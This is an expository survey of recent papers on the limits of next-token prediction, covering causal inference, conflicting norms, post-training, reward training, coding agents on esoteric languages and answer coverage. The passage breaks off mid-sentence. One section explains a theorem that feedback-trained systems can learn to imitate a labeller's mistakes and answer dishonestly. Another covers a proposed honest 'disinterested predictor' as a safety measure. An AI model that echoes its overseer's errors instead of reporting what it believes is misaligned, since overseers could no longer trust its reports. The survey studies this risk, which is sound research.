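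Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker assumptions that limit how much the missing outcomes can differ from the observed ones. If we know only that doctors tended to treat sicker patients, then the untreated patients would have died at a rate of at most 33% with the drug, and the treated patients at a rate of at least 18% without it. The overall death rate would then be between 16.5% and 33% if everyone were treated, and between 18% and 59% if no one were.

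The ranges still overlap, but the assumption can reverse the decision. One cautious policy is to choose the option with the better worst case. Without the assumption, that means treating no one (59% against 66.5%), and with the assumption it means treating everyone (33% against 59%). Minimising the largest possible regret reverses the decision in the same way. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theorists don't agree on one best criterion.

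Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. They point out that machine-learning researchers usually fill gaps in data by assuming that values are missing at random, and that many expect a large number of recorded variables to make this assumption safe. This is evidence about how researchers handle incomplete datasets, but much weaker evidence about a language model, which may have read that doctors give a certain drug to their sickest patients. The underlying limit also applies to people, and they leave open that a different kind of AI might find a better approach.

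### Causal models and robust agents

A system that copes with enough changes in its surroundings must have causal knowledge, however it acquired that knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove this for an agent that makes good decisions across a large set of interventions on its environment. They show that the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff.

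The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a pavement is wet, and always makes the better bet. We tell it that somebody will pour water on the pavement with probability q. If the pavement would be wet anyway with probability p, the agent should bet on "wet" once q + (1 − q)p exceeds 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. We then tell the agent that the sprinkler is off and repeat the test. If it now switches at about 0.444, its bets imply that turning off the sprinkler lowers p from 0.2 to 0.1.

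The model is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal. If they fall slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions, and for any goal that depends on the same variables.

The theorem requires robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, and an agent that has to handle only a few kinds of change can manage with less causal knowledge. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, like the bet on the pavement, so it doesn't apply directly to the hospital. A later paper, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

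The theorem doesn't rule out a predictor learning a causal model, but the training data must contain enough information to identify one. Data that show only how often a disease and a symptom occur together don't reveal which causes the other without further assumptions. But Richens and Everitt mention a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When experimenters altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the whole board.

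### The predictive-causal gap

Liu (2026), a physicist, claims in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that predictors fail more generally by learning whatever is easiest to predict instead of what matters causally, and that greater scale makes this worse. The main experiment simulates two numbers that change over time, labelled the "system" and the "environment". Each follows a linear rule with Gaussian noise, and the environment also influences the system. A small network learns to compress both numbers into one whose next value is predictable from its current value.

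Liu trained networks on 539 versions of this process, five times each. Causal fidelity, the share of the summary's sensitivity that belongs to the system variable, averaged 0.49, and only 2.5% of the versions exceeded 0.70. Liu also proves that, for some processes of this kind, the best linear summary depends more on the environment than on the system. This happens when the environment is easier to predict because it changes more slowly or has less noise.

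The setting is too narrow to support the conclusion about language models. The network must compress two numbers into one, so it loses information, and it also determines its own prediction target. A language model has to predict the actual next token and can't substitute an easier target. An average of 0.49 means the summaries were about equally sensitive to both variables, as one would expect from a randomly chosen direction. "Causal" is also a misleading name for this measure. The environment is a cause of the system's behaviour in these equations, so a summary that tracks the environment may contain the causal information someone needs.

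In a second, more informative experiment, Liu trained recurrent networks on a nonlinear oscillator with a changing environment. The environment dominated the networks' internal representation in 55% of tasks when they had to predict both the oscillator and the environment, compared with 24% when they had to predict only the oscillator. After a change in the environment, the median error rose by 82% in the first group and stayed the same in the second. The choice of what to predict can therefore affect how well a predictor copes with a shift. This is a reason to choose the target carefully, but both groups learned by prediction.

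### Experiments that people have written down

The hospital's records contain only what doctors chose to do and what followed. A language model's training text also contains reports of experiments. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so severe cases are about equally common in both groups. If everyone takes the treatment they were assigned, then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{treated, randomised}) = P(\text{death} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{treat}))$$

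The left side is an ordinary conditional probability. A model can learn it from trial reports as it learns anything else from text, without running a trial. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data now include the results of interventions. Text also contains causal explanations. A sentence such as "we reserved the drug for the sickest patients" supplies the assumption that reversed the decision above.

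The model still has to apply what it has learned when someone asks for advice. If a prompt reads like one of the hospital's own files, next-token training favours 33%, the correct continuation of such a file. But if the prompt asks what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, the correct answer is 22.5%. A model that has learned both figures can still give the wrong one because the wording suggests the wrong kind of document.

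Plečko and colleagues add that even correct causal assumptions guarantee nothing if the model's ordinary probabilities are wrong. This is true of exact answers, but Richens and Everitt's converse result shows that decisions based on the right causal structure and slightly wrong probabilities will be only slightly worse than the best ones.

A harder limit is that people have run trials on only a small share of the questions that matter, and in many of those trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug. For a drug that nobody has tried, the text contains only theory and comparisons with other drugs. A doctor who has read the same text is just as uncertain but can help run a trial, whereas a model that only predicts can't learn the result until someone else publishes it.

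## Prediction and conflicting norms

Users with different goals can often share one set of probabilities because they agree on which predictions are correct, but users with different norms may disagree about that, and then no single answer can satisfy them all. This is the simplest proof of step 5 of the argument, although it applies to much more than prediction.

### One request with two correct answers

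An American office and a British office each ask a system to write the date 4 March 2027 as three numbers separated by slashes. The American office accepts only 03/04/2027 and the British office accepts only 04/03/2027. The requests are identical, so the system can't determine which office sent each one.

Let x be the request, A the set of answers that the American office accepts, and B the set that the British office accepts.

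1. The system receives the same x from both offices, so it gives each answer with the same probability to both. Its success rate is P(A | x) for the American office and P(B | x) for the British one.
2. A and B have no answer in common, so P(A | x) + P(B | x) is at most 1.
3. Two numbers that sum to at most 1 can't both be above 1/2. The lower success rate is therefore at most 1/2.

With k offices, no two of which accept the same answer, the lowest success rate is at most 1/k.

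A system that chooses the date format by coin toss reaches the limit of 1/2 for both offices. A next-token predictor may do worse. If 80% of such dates in its training text use the American form, an ideal predictor writes the British form only 20% of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it always writes the American form, which the British office can't accept.

The proof does not depend on how the system learned, how much data it saw or how much computing power it has, so a clerk with thirty years' experience who receives the same request faces the same limit.

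Most regimes conflict on only some inputs. If both offices send the same mix of requests and disagree about a share c of them, the two success rates can sum to at most 2 − c, so the lower one is at most 1 − c/2. If the offices disagree about 2% of requests, a system could still succeed 99% of the time for each office.

### Removing the conflict

If the request says "for the London office", the two inputs are no longer the same and the bound doesn't apply. Even an uncertain clue helps. Suppose each request comes with a clue c, which has probability P_A(c) in American requests and P_B(c) in British ones. If the system gives the American form with probability a(c), it can give the British form with probability at most 1 − a(c). The success rates then satisfy

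$$r_A+r_B\;\le\;1+\sum_c \big(P_A(c)-P_B(c)\big)\,a(c)\;\le\;1+\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B)$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of clues. If 90% of American requests mention dollars and only 10% of British ones do, the distance is 0.8, and a system that follows this clue succeeds 90% of the time for both offices. Inferring the regime from the rest of the prompt, as in-context learning allows, works in the same way.

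The system can also ask which office the date is for, if the offices allow questions. Abstaining prevents wrong dates but doesn't count as success unless both offices accept "I can't tell which format you need" as a reply. If they do, A and B have an answer in common and step 2 of the proof fails. The bound therefore matters most where a system has to answer immediately, with no information about who is asking.

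### What people want from a model's probabilities

Users can also disagree about what a model's probabilities should describe. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes three distributions that people want from the same model. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers mention heads in 75% of the sentences about its tosses.

- The completion distribution describes how a text is likely to continue. It gives "heads" a probability of 75%.
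- The event distribution describes the coin, and gives heads 60%.
- The response distribution describes how to answer someone who wants a correct guess. It gives "heads" 100%, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time.

Next-token training optimizes models to match the completion distribution, which often differs from the event distribution. For example, people seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green.

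Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often mix these distributions up. A model that is only 30% sure of somebody's birthday should still give the most likely date every time if the aim is accuracy, and it should say in words how unsure it is. Its probability of generating that date is then a poor measure of its confidence. They raise this objection against a 2024 predecessor of the hallucination bound described earlier, which assumed that generated answers should be calibrated. The later version largely avoids the objection by limiting its claim to base models.

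Another example is the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, Wagner and Abend suppose that 80% of people would say "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure". A model that reproduces these proportions will answer "flat" to about one user in ten, perhaps with complete confidence. A model built to be accurate would answer every time that most people think the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that some people disagree.

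The share of people who give an answer isn't the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Wagner and Abend relate the flat-Earth example to David Hume's point that statements about how things are don't by themselves imply how things ought to be. The connection is fairly loose, since the shape of the Earth is a matter of fact. The only "ought" in the example is the decision that a model should report the facts rather than the distribution of opinions.

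### Three questions about a norm

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a clinic not to tell her parents about a prescription. Someone could ask a language model any of the following:

- What would most people say the clinic should do?
- What does the clinic's written policy require?
- Should the clinic follow that policy, or do what most people would say?

The question of what people would say is a prediction problem, because a survey can show whether the answer was right. A model may answer it badly if the people who write about such cases differ from those surveyed, but more representative data would help.

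Working out what the policy requires is also a prediction problem, provided that the prompt names the policy and the model has learned it or can read it. If the policy is vague, the model has to predict how the clinic's ethics committee would rule. Past rulings provide data for that prediction, and future rulings can show whether it was right.

Predictions alone don't settle whether the clinic should follow the policy. Two systems could assign identical probabilities to every text, survey result and committee ruling, yet one could advise clinics to follow their written policies while the other advises them to do what most people want. No measure of how well their predictions fit the data would rank one system above the other. Similarly, the probability of an illness doesn't determine a doctor's threshold for treating it.

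The training text contains many arguments about which standards should apply. A model can learn these arguments and predict what a thoughtful ethicist would conclude, which may be very useful, but someone still has to decide to follow the ethicist rather than a lawyer or a parent. A higher standard, such as a national law on medical confidentiality, can settle the matter for the clinic. The remaining problem is to predict what the law requires, but only because someone has already decided that the law takes priority over the policy.

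People can't make this decision by fitting data either. A doctor who has read every survey and ruling still has to choose between conflicting norms, and so does the person who writes a model's instructions.

### What people do and what they approve of

People don't always act in the way they say others should. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting what people actually do. In 120 pairs of openly released models, they compared a base model with a post-trained version from the same provider. Both models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

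- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to buy.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item, and either can deal with someone else instead.
- In repeated matrix games, the players make ten rounds of simple choices. One such game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects.

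The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probability it gave each choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They compared models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted choices, or in which both models predicted very poorly.

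Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The advantage disappeared in the first round and in one-round games.

| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
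| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

These are counts of wins, so they don't mean that base models were ten times as accurate. Among the largest models, the median difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by what post-training rewards. In games played once, people stay fairly close to textbook solutions, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to those solutions too. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and build reputations. Raters tend not to approve of bluffing and retaliation, so training on their approval makes a model expect less of both. In the standard theory, the best model after such training is

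$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the base model's distribution, r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Suppose the base model expects retaliation 60% of the time and forgiveness 40%, and the reward multiplies the weight of forgiveness by six. The weights become 0.6 and 2.4, so the new model expects forgiveness 80% of the time. If people really do retaliate in 60% of cases, post-training has made the prediction much worse.

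The experiment didn't test this mechanism directly. Post-trained models may also have an advantage in games played once because these games are common in textbooks. But post-training can't simply have damaged the models' general abilities, because they would then have done worse in every setting. The opponents were language models, although the players either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible. Shapira and colleagues couldn't include closed models because their base versions are not available.

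Naming the norm in the prompt did not remove this conflict for these models, though in principle it should. Base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do. They also won about five to one when both models received the same plain text, so the format of the prompt doesn't explain the gap.

### Learning a norm from refusals

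Often nobody states the norm, and a newcomer has to work it out from how others react. The experiments in *Reading the Room*, the source of the "brimble" norm, put language models in this position. A small model joined two others discussing difficult exam questions. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed their hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." Their reasoning helped the newcomer answer correctly, so learning the norm improved its score.

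Newcomers given only a record of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a frontier model. The researchers then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before they were sent. The most successful design gave the editor transcripts of the members' messages and told it to match them, and the edited messages followed the norm about 61% of the time. Designs that first put the rule into words, or compared accepted messages with refused ones, did worse on average. Across all designs, norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, were much easier to follow than norms that required an exact count, which the messages met only 17% of the time.

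The researchers next gave individual members harmless habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm most often also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the editor's written description of the rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

Copying everything members write helps predict their writing, but it is a poor way to find out which rules they enforce. The evidence could often distinguish habits from enforced rules. For example, if one member writes "velmish" and the other never does, yet the group accepts both, the word can't be compulsory. The models made little use of such evidence.

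Newcomers also kept copying when it hurt their performance. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers that copied the sonnet had little room left for the norm or the answer. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. By contrast, research cited in the paper found that young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

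All of these models had gone through post-training, so the experiments don't isolate what prediction can do. But they weaken the suggestion that thirty posts from the "brimble" forum would be enough for a model to follow the forum's rule reliably, because models given similar evidence often failed.

### When a norm changes

Communities also replace their norms, so a system that adapts may no longer be solving the same problem. In *General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes*, Osmani (2026) gives each regime an evaluator, which assesses the system's performance. Part of the evaluator is a "protected core", such as a safety condition, a minimum score or a ranking that has to stay the same. Osmani proposes that the learning problem stays the same after a change of regime only if the change preserves this core, exactly or up to an agreed equivalence.

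In the example of the two offices, the core might be that readers identify the right day. A system that moves from the American office to the British one is then still working on the same problem, even though the two offices never accept the same answer. If the core were the American format, the move would start a new problem.

Osmani argues that one fixed score can't always represent such changes faithfully. Suppose a developer scores a system by its usefulness U, minus a penalty λ if it breaks a protected rule. If λ is 10 and breaking the rule raises U by 12, the system scores higher by breaking it. A rule that no gain can outweigh needs an infinite penalty or a separate check. Osmani accepts that a fixed learning problem can include a fixed rule as a constraint. The problem is harder when the rules depend on commitments from earlier regimes, which the system has to remember. One could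 add those commitments to the system's state, but Osmani regards this as rebuilding the framework inside the old one.

This is mostly a matter of definition, and it doesn't limit what a predictor can learn. A model can train on labeled examples of both date formats in one ordinary learning problem. The framework is more useful as a warning about evidence, because good performance under one norm is evidence of good performance under another only to the extent that the two share a core. Someone also has to specify that core, so the framework doesn't settle which standard should apply.

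### Telling the truth or agreeing with the labeller

Sometimes two norms agree on every training example, so nobody can tell from the system's behaviour on those examples which one it has learned. In the engineer example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the two norms are "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say".

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs, and 50 of them contain a subtle bug that the engineer always misses. A system that reports the truth agrees with 950 labels, while one that imitates the engineer agrees with all 1,000, so training on these labels favours imitation. The paper proves more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible under that evaluator's feedback imitates the evaluator and is dishonest. "Honest" here means giving the answer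 that the system considers most probable.

Without those 50 programs, every label is correct and both systems fit the feedback equally well, though they still disagree about any new program with the subtle bug. The paper proves that a training method may produce the imitator if it doesn't favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training.

The theorem shows that this outcome can occur, but doesn't establish how likely it is. A real training method has an inductive bias, which could favour honest answers or imitation. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables. It applies to any training that relies only on feedback about behaviour, so switching from prediction to rewards doesn't avoid the problem. Developers would need some other source of information, such as evidence about what happens inside the network.

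### A predictor that separates claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid the problem by changing the predictor's training data. Ordinary text mixes facts with assertions, so they propose rewriting it to separate the two. Measurements, proofs and program outputs become statements of fact, and nearly everything else becomes a record of what a source said and when. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat".

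The truth of the claim is then a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor has to assign it a probability. Whenever a source asserts something, training must include the truth of the assertion among the possible explanations for why the source made it. A user can then ask either whether the Earth is flat or whether a given person would say so. The form of the question shows which is meant, so the user in effect names the regime in every query.

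The predictor is "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It estimates only the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a starting distribution over explanations. A separate program withholds an answer if the predicted risk of a specified harm rises too much.

The case for accuracy depends on several assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments:

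- With enough data, the best explanations of what people say include facts about the world. If a thousand posts report that a bridge is closed, the closure explains them all more simply than a thousand unrelated decisions to write about it.
- The predictor learns to interpret statements of fact as people intend them, even in fields where its data contain almost nothing but claims.
- Its answers approach the ideal probabilities on the questions that people ask in use, apart from a share of questions that shrinks towards zero.

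A shared misconception can also explain a thousand posts, so preferring simple explanations doesn't always lead to the truth. "The engineer would approve this program" explains the engineer's labels at least as well as "this program is correct". Other data, such as reports of approved programs that later crashed, could distinguish these explanations. The proposal therefore helps most where the data contain evidence that doesn't depend on the labeller's judgement. The assumption about questions in use is also strong, because it presupposes much of the generalization in dispute.

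Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They also state that their accuracy claims hold in the limit of infinite data and computation. They consider eliciting latent knowledge only partly solved, since a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, and the argument that both are small is informal.

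The proposal separates predicting moral opinions from choosing a moral standard. The dataset records that someone said "torture is wrong", and whether they said it is a factual matter that doesn't depend on one's views about ethics. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the predictor will arrive at moral truth, if there is such a thing. People must also specify which harm the separate program guards against and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harm a very difficult normative question and leave it open.

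## What feedback, tools and reinforcement learning add

A model trained only on fixed text gets no feedback on whether its own answers are right. Developers add such feedback to most finished products by scoring the model's answers during training, or by letting it run programs and receive the results while it works. The word "alone" excludes both additions, so the success of these products supports the case for prediction only if prediction explains that success better than the additions do.

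### Training on scored answers

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a question and writes one or more answers.
2. A checker scores each answer. It might compare the final number with a known solution, run tests on a program, or estimate how much people would like the answer.
3. Gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

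For a question x and an answer y, prediction and reward training change the weights in these average directions:

$$\text{prediction: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \qquad \text{reward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to y, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. In prediction, y comes from the training text, whereas in reward training the model writes y, and the change is scaled in proportion to y's score r.

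Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and a single weight sets the log-odds of that answer. Training on a text that contains the right answer raises that weight in proportion to 1 − p. Rewarding the model with one point for each right answer raises it, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p). If p is 0.1, these values are 0.9 and 0.09. If p is one in a million, the first is still almost 1, but the second is about one in a million, because the model almost never produces a right answer to reward. Prediction can therefore teach an answer that the model would practically never find by itself.

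If most writers get a question wrong, an ideal predictor gets it wrong as often as they do, but reward training with a good checker can still push the model towards the right answer. Reward training also uses text that the model wrote, so it can correct what the model does after openings that never occur in the training documents. The next-token loss doesn't constrain the model's behavior after those openings.

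However, the reward objective is still an average over a distribution of questions, so a model can score well and still fail in rare regimes, as it can with next-token loss. The checker also applies only one standard, so a program that passes the tests gets full marks even if nobody can read it. Critics object that prediction yields competence relative to one distribution, and the same objection applies to reward training.

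Tools, by contrast, don't have to change the model's weights. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the prompt. Even with fixed weights, the model can use this output, which may contain information about the case at hand that no training text included. Suppose a system writes a correct program one time in ten. If it can test its programs reliably, it finds a correct one within 20 independent attempts 88% of the time, compared with 10% if it can't tell which attempts are correct.

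### Programming in languages that few people use

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested how well models program in unfamiliar languages. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to standard textbook algorithms, and counted a program as correct only if it passed six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to solve the same problems in five languages designed to be strange.

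| Language | What a program consists of | GitHub repositories tagged with its name |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code, for comparison | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which can run in any of four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 |
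| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 |

With documentation for the language in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five languages, and all the solved problems came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their table imply a smaller one, from 26 to 31 solved problems out of 2,000. The best result overall was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the error messages and the expected output.

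*EsoLang-Bench* concluded in an early abstract that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already learned in training. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. According to an appendix, the worked examples were problems from the benchmark. If so, the Whitespace prompts contained working programs for three of the 80 problems, yet every model scored zero. Models could have solved those three by copying, so ignorance of the language can't fully explain the scores. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible characters, such as the marks around a block of code, which made the interpreter (the program that runs the code) reject the answer.

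The languages are also hard for reasons other than rarity. Brainfuck has no built-in numbers beyond single bytes, so even adding two integers takes a long program, and one misplaced symbol can break it. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge they haven't isolated the cause. Doing so would require inventing a language as complex as a familiar one and varying how often models see it in training.

All five models had already gone through post-training. Sharma and Chopra argue, plausibly, that developers have no commercial reason to train on these languages, but the scores still come from finished products tested without tools, not from models trained only to predict.

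### The same languages with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents the same problems. These agents are language models with software that lets them edit files and run commands. The study excluded Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

For each language, each agent worked through all 80 problems in order. It could test programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit a solution to each problem, and the only feedback on a submission was how many of the six hidden tests it had passed. The first two rows of the table give scores from the earlier study for models that received only the documentation and the problem.

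| System | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, no tools | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, no tools | 0% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
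| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 xhigh (the model at a very high reasoning setting) went from almost complete failure to almost complete success, leaving hardly any room for newer models to do better on these four languages. Scores from two repeat sessions for each agent and language differed by at most two problems.

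On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. Opus 4.6 first wrote Brainfuck by hand, but its 1,884-byte program for adding two integers failed. It then wrote a Python generator that tracked what each memory cell held. The generator produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test, and Opus reused parts of the generator on later problems.

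Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones, with scores between 55 and 79. The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing the command line's other uses.

These results roughly indicate how much each addition helped. In the first study, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved two Brainfuck problems without tools and five after up to five rounds of feedback. It solved 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 when it could use generators. Testing, revising and keeping notes therefore helped a good deal, but generators helped more. The studies aren't perfectly comparable. For example, Sharma and colleagues told the agents that the Whitespace interpreter ignores visible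 characters, whereas the first study's interpreter rejected them.

Access to an interpreter alone did not produce high accuracy. In early tests reported on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page, agents with interpreters achieved only about twice the accuracy of prompting, and the best agent, OpenAI's Codex, reached 13.8% on Brainfuck. In the June study, Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 no matter how many test runs it was allowed.

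Knowing the strategy was not enough either. Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test the output. On Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without the advice. It solved 64 when they also gave it a small library of working Python helpers, which contained no solutions to the problems. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 problems on its own, 8 with the advice and 53 with the library. Haiku solved 4 on its own, 3 with the advice and 7 with the library.

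If "alone" means a frozen model that receives only a question, the first study fits the critics' prediction well. The second shows that failure in that condition is a poor guide to what the same model can do with tools. But the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Their training text contained an enormous amount of Python, and the tools let them apply that knowledge to a language they could barely write. They also had an interpreter that immediately ran any program and showed them what it did, whereas nothing comparable exists for checking advice on a tax ruling.

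The four languages are rare but public, so the agents may have seen examples in training. Some newer tests use invented languages to avoid this. For *CFLBench*, Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues built 19 small languages that share a vocabulary but differ in how they decide which command runs next. A system has to work out the rules by studying a few examples and running programs. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses one private language and gives each model 50 attempts. Nine of the first 16 models tested solved only a sixth of the tasks, though those models are now old.

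### How a lower loss can lead to worse results

If tools and rewards work by selecting among a model's attempts, the model has to produce a good attempt often enough. The next-token loss doesn't measure this directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a quantity that comes closer. For a data distribution p and a model q, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{x,\;y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

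This is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they should have. When this share is low, a system that draws about N answers and keeps the best will rarely miss what the data contain.

Suppose every answer in the data is correct, and compare two models. The first gives correct answers half the probability they should have on every question. The second gives them the right probability on 95% of questions, but only a thousandth of it on the other 5%.

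| Model | Excess loss per answer | Success with one attempt | Success with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the right probability everywhere | 0.69 nats | 50% | 99.998% |
| Perfect on 95% of questions, nearly hopeless on the rest | 0.35 nats | 95% | 95.1% |

The second model has the lower loss and does better on a first attempt. The first model does better with a checker and 16 attempts, because there are no questions it almost always gets wrong. The problem of rare regimes therefore also determines how much later selection can achieve.

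Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained models on a graph puzzle. The excess loss fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than the loss did, and the version with the lowest excess loss wasn't the best.

A sufficiently low loss does guarantee good coverage. If KL is the excess loss over a whole answer, in nats, then

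$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

With an excess loss of 0.1 nats and N = 1,000, the bound is about 1.7%. But excess loss usually grows with answer length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has an excess loss of 10 nats, and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem is more favourable to prediction. It shows that next-token training on a finite sample can produce a model with good coverage even when the model's loss on new text is very high. For example, an event that happens once in 1,000 cases may be missing from a sample of 500. A model that copies the sample's frequencies then gives the event a probability of zero, which makes the model's expected loss infinite, but it still covers 99.9% of cases. The theorem extends this idea to whole texts, with a bound that doesn't grow explicitly with their length.

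The theorem assumes that some model in the set being trained could match the data exactly. More importantly, it concerns only coverage of the training distribution. Chen and colleagues see little hope that a model will cover a new task unless its pretraining data cover that task reasonably well. On this view, pretraining supplies a range of possible answers, and later training selects among them. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a model's success when given many attempts is a good predictor of its success after reinforcement learning, though they note that the reason is less well understood.

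Rewards can do more than a literal reading of this view suggests. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so training has almost no correct solutions to reinforce. But it solves two-step problems a quarter of the time. If rewards on those raise its accuracy per step to 99%, and the skill carries over to longer problems, it will solve the 20-step problem 82% of the time.

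### When rewards produce reasoning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. The model receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down any number of intermediate points, and it gets a reward only if the end it finally reaches is correct.

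Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can answer reliably in a single step when the chains are long enough. One layer is enough if the model writes out the route. But the route doesn't have to be efficient to earn the reward, so a model that moves back and forth along the right chain also eventually receives the full reward.

The result depends on the training examples:

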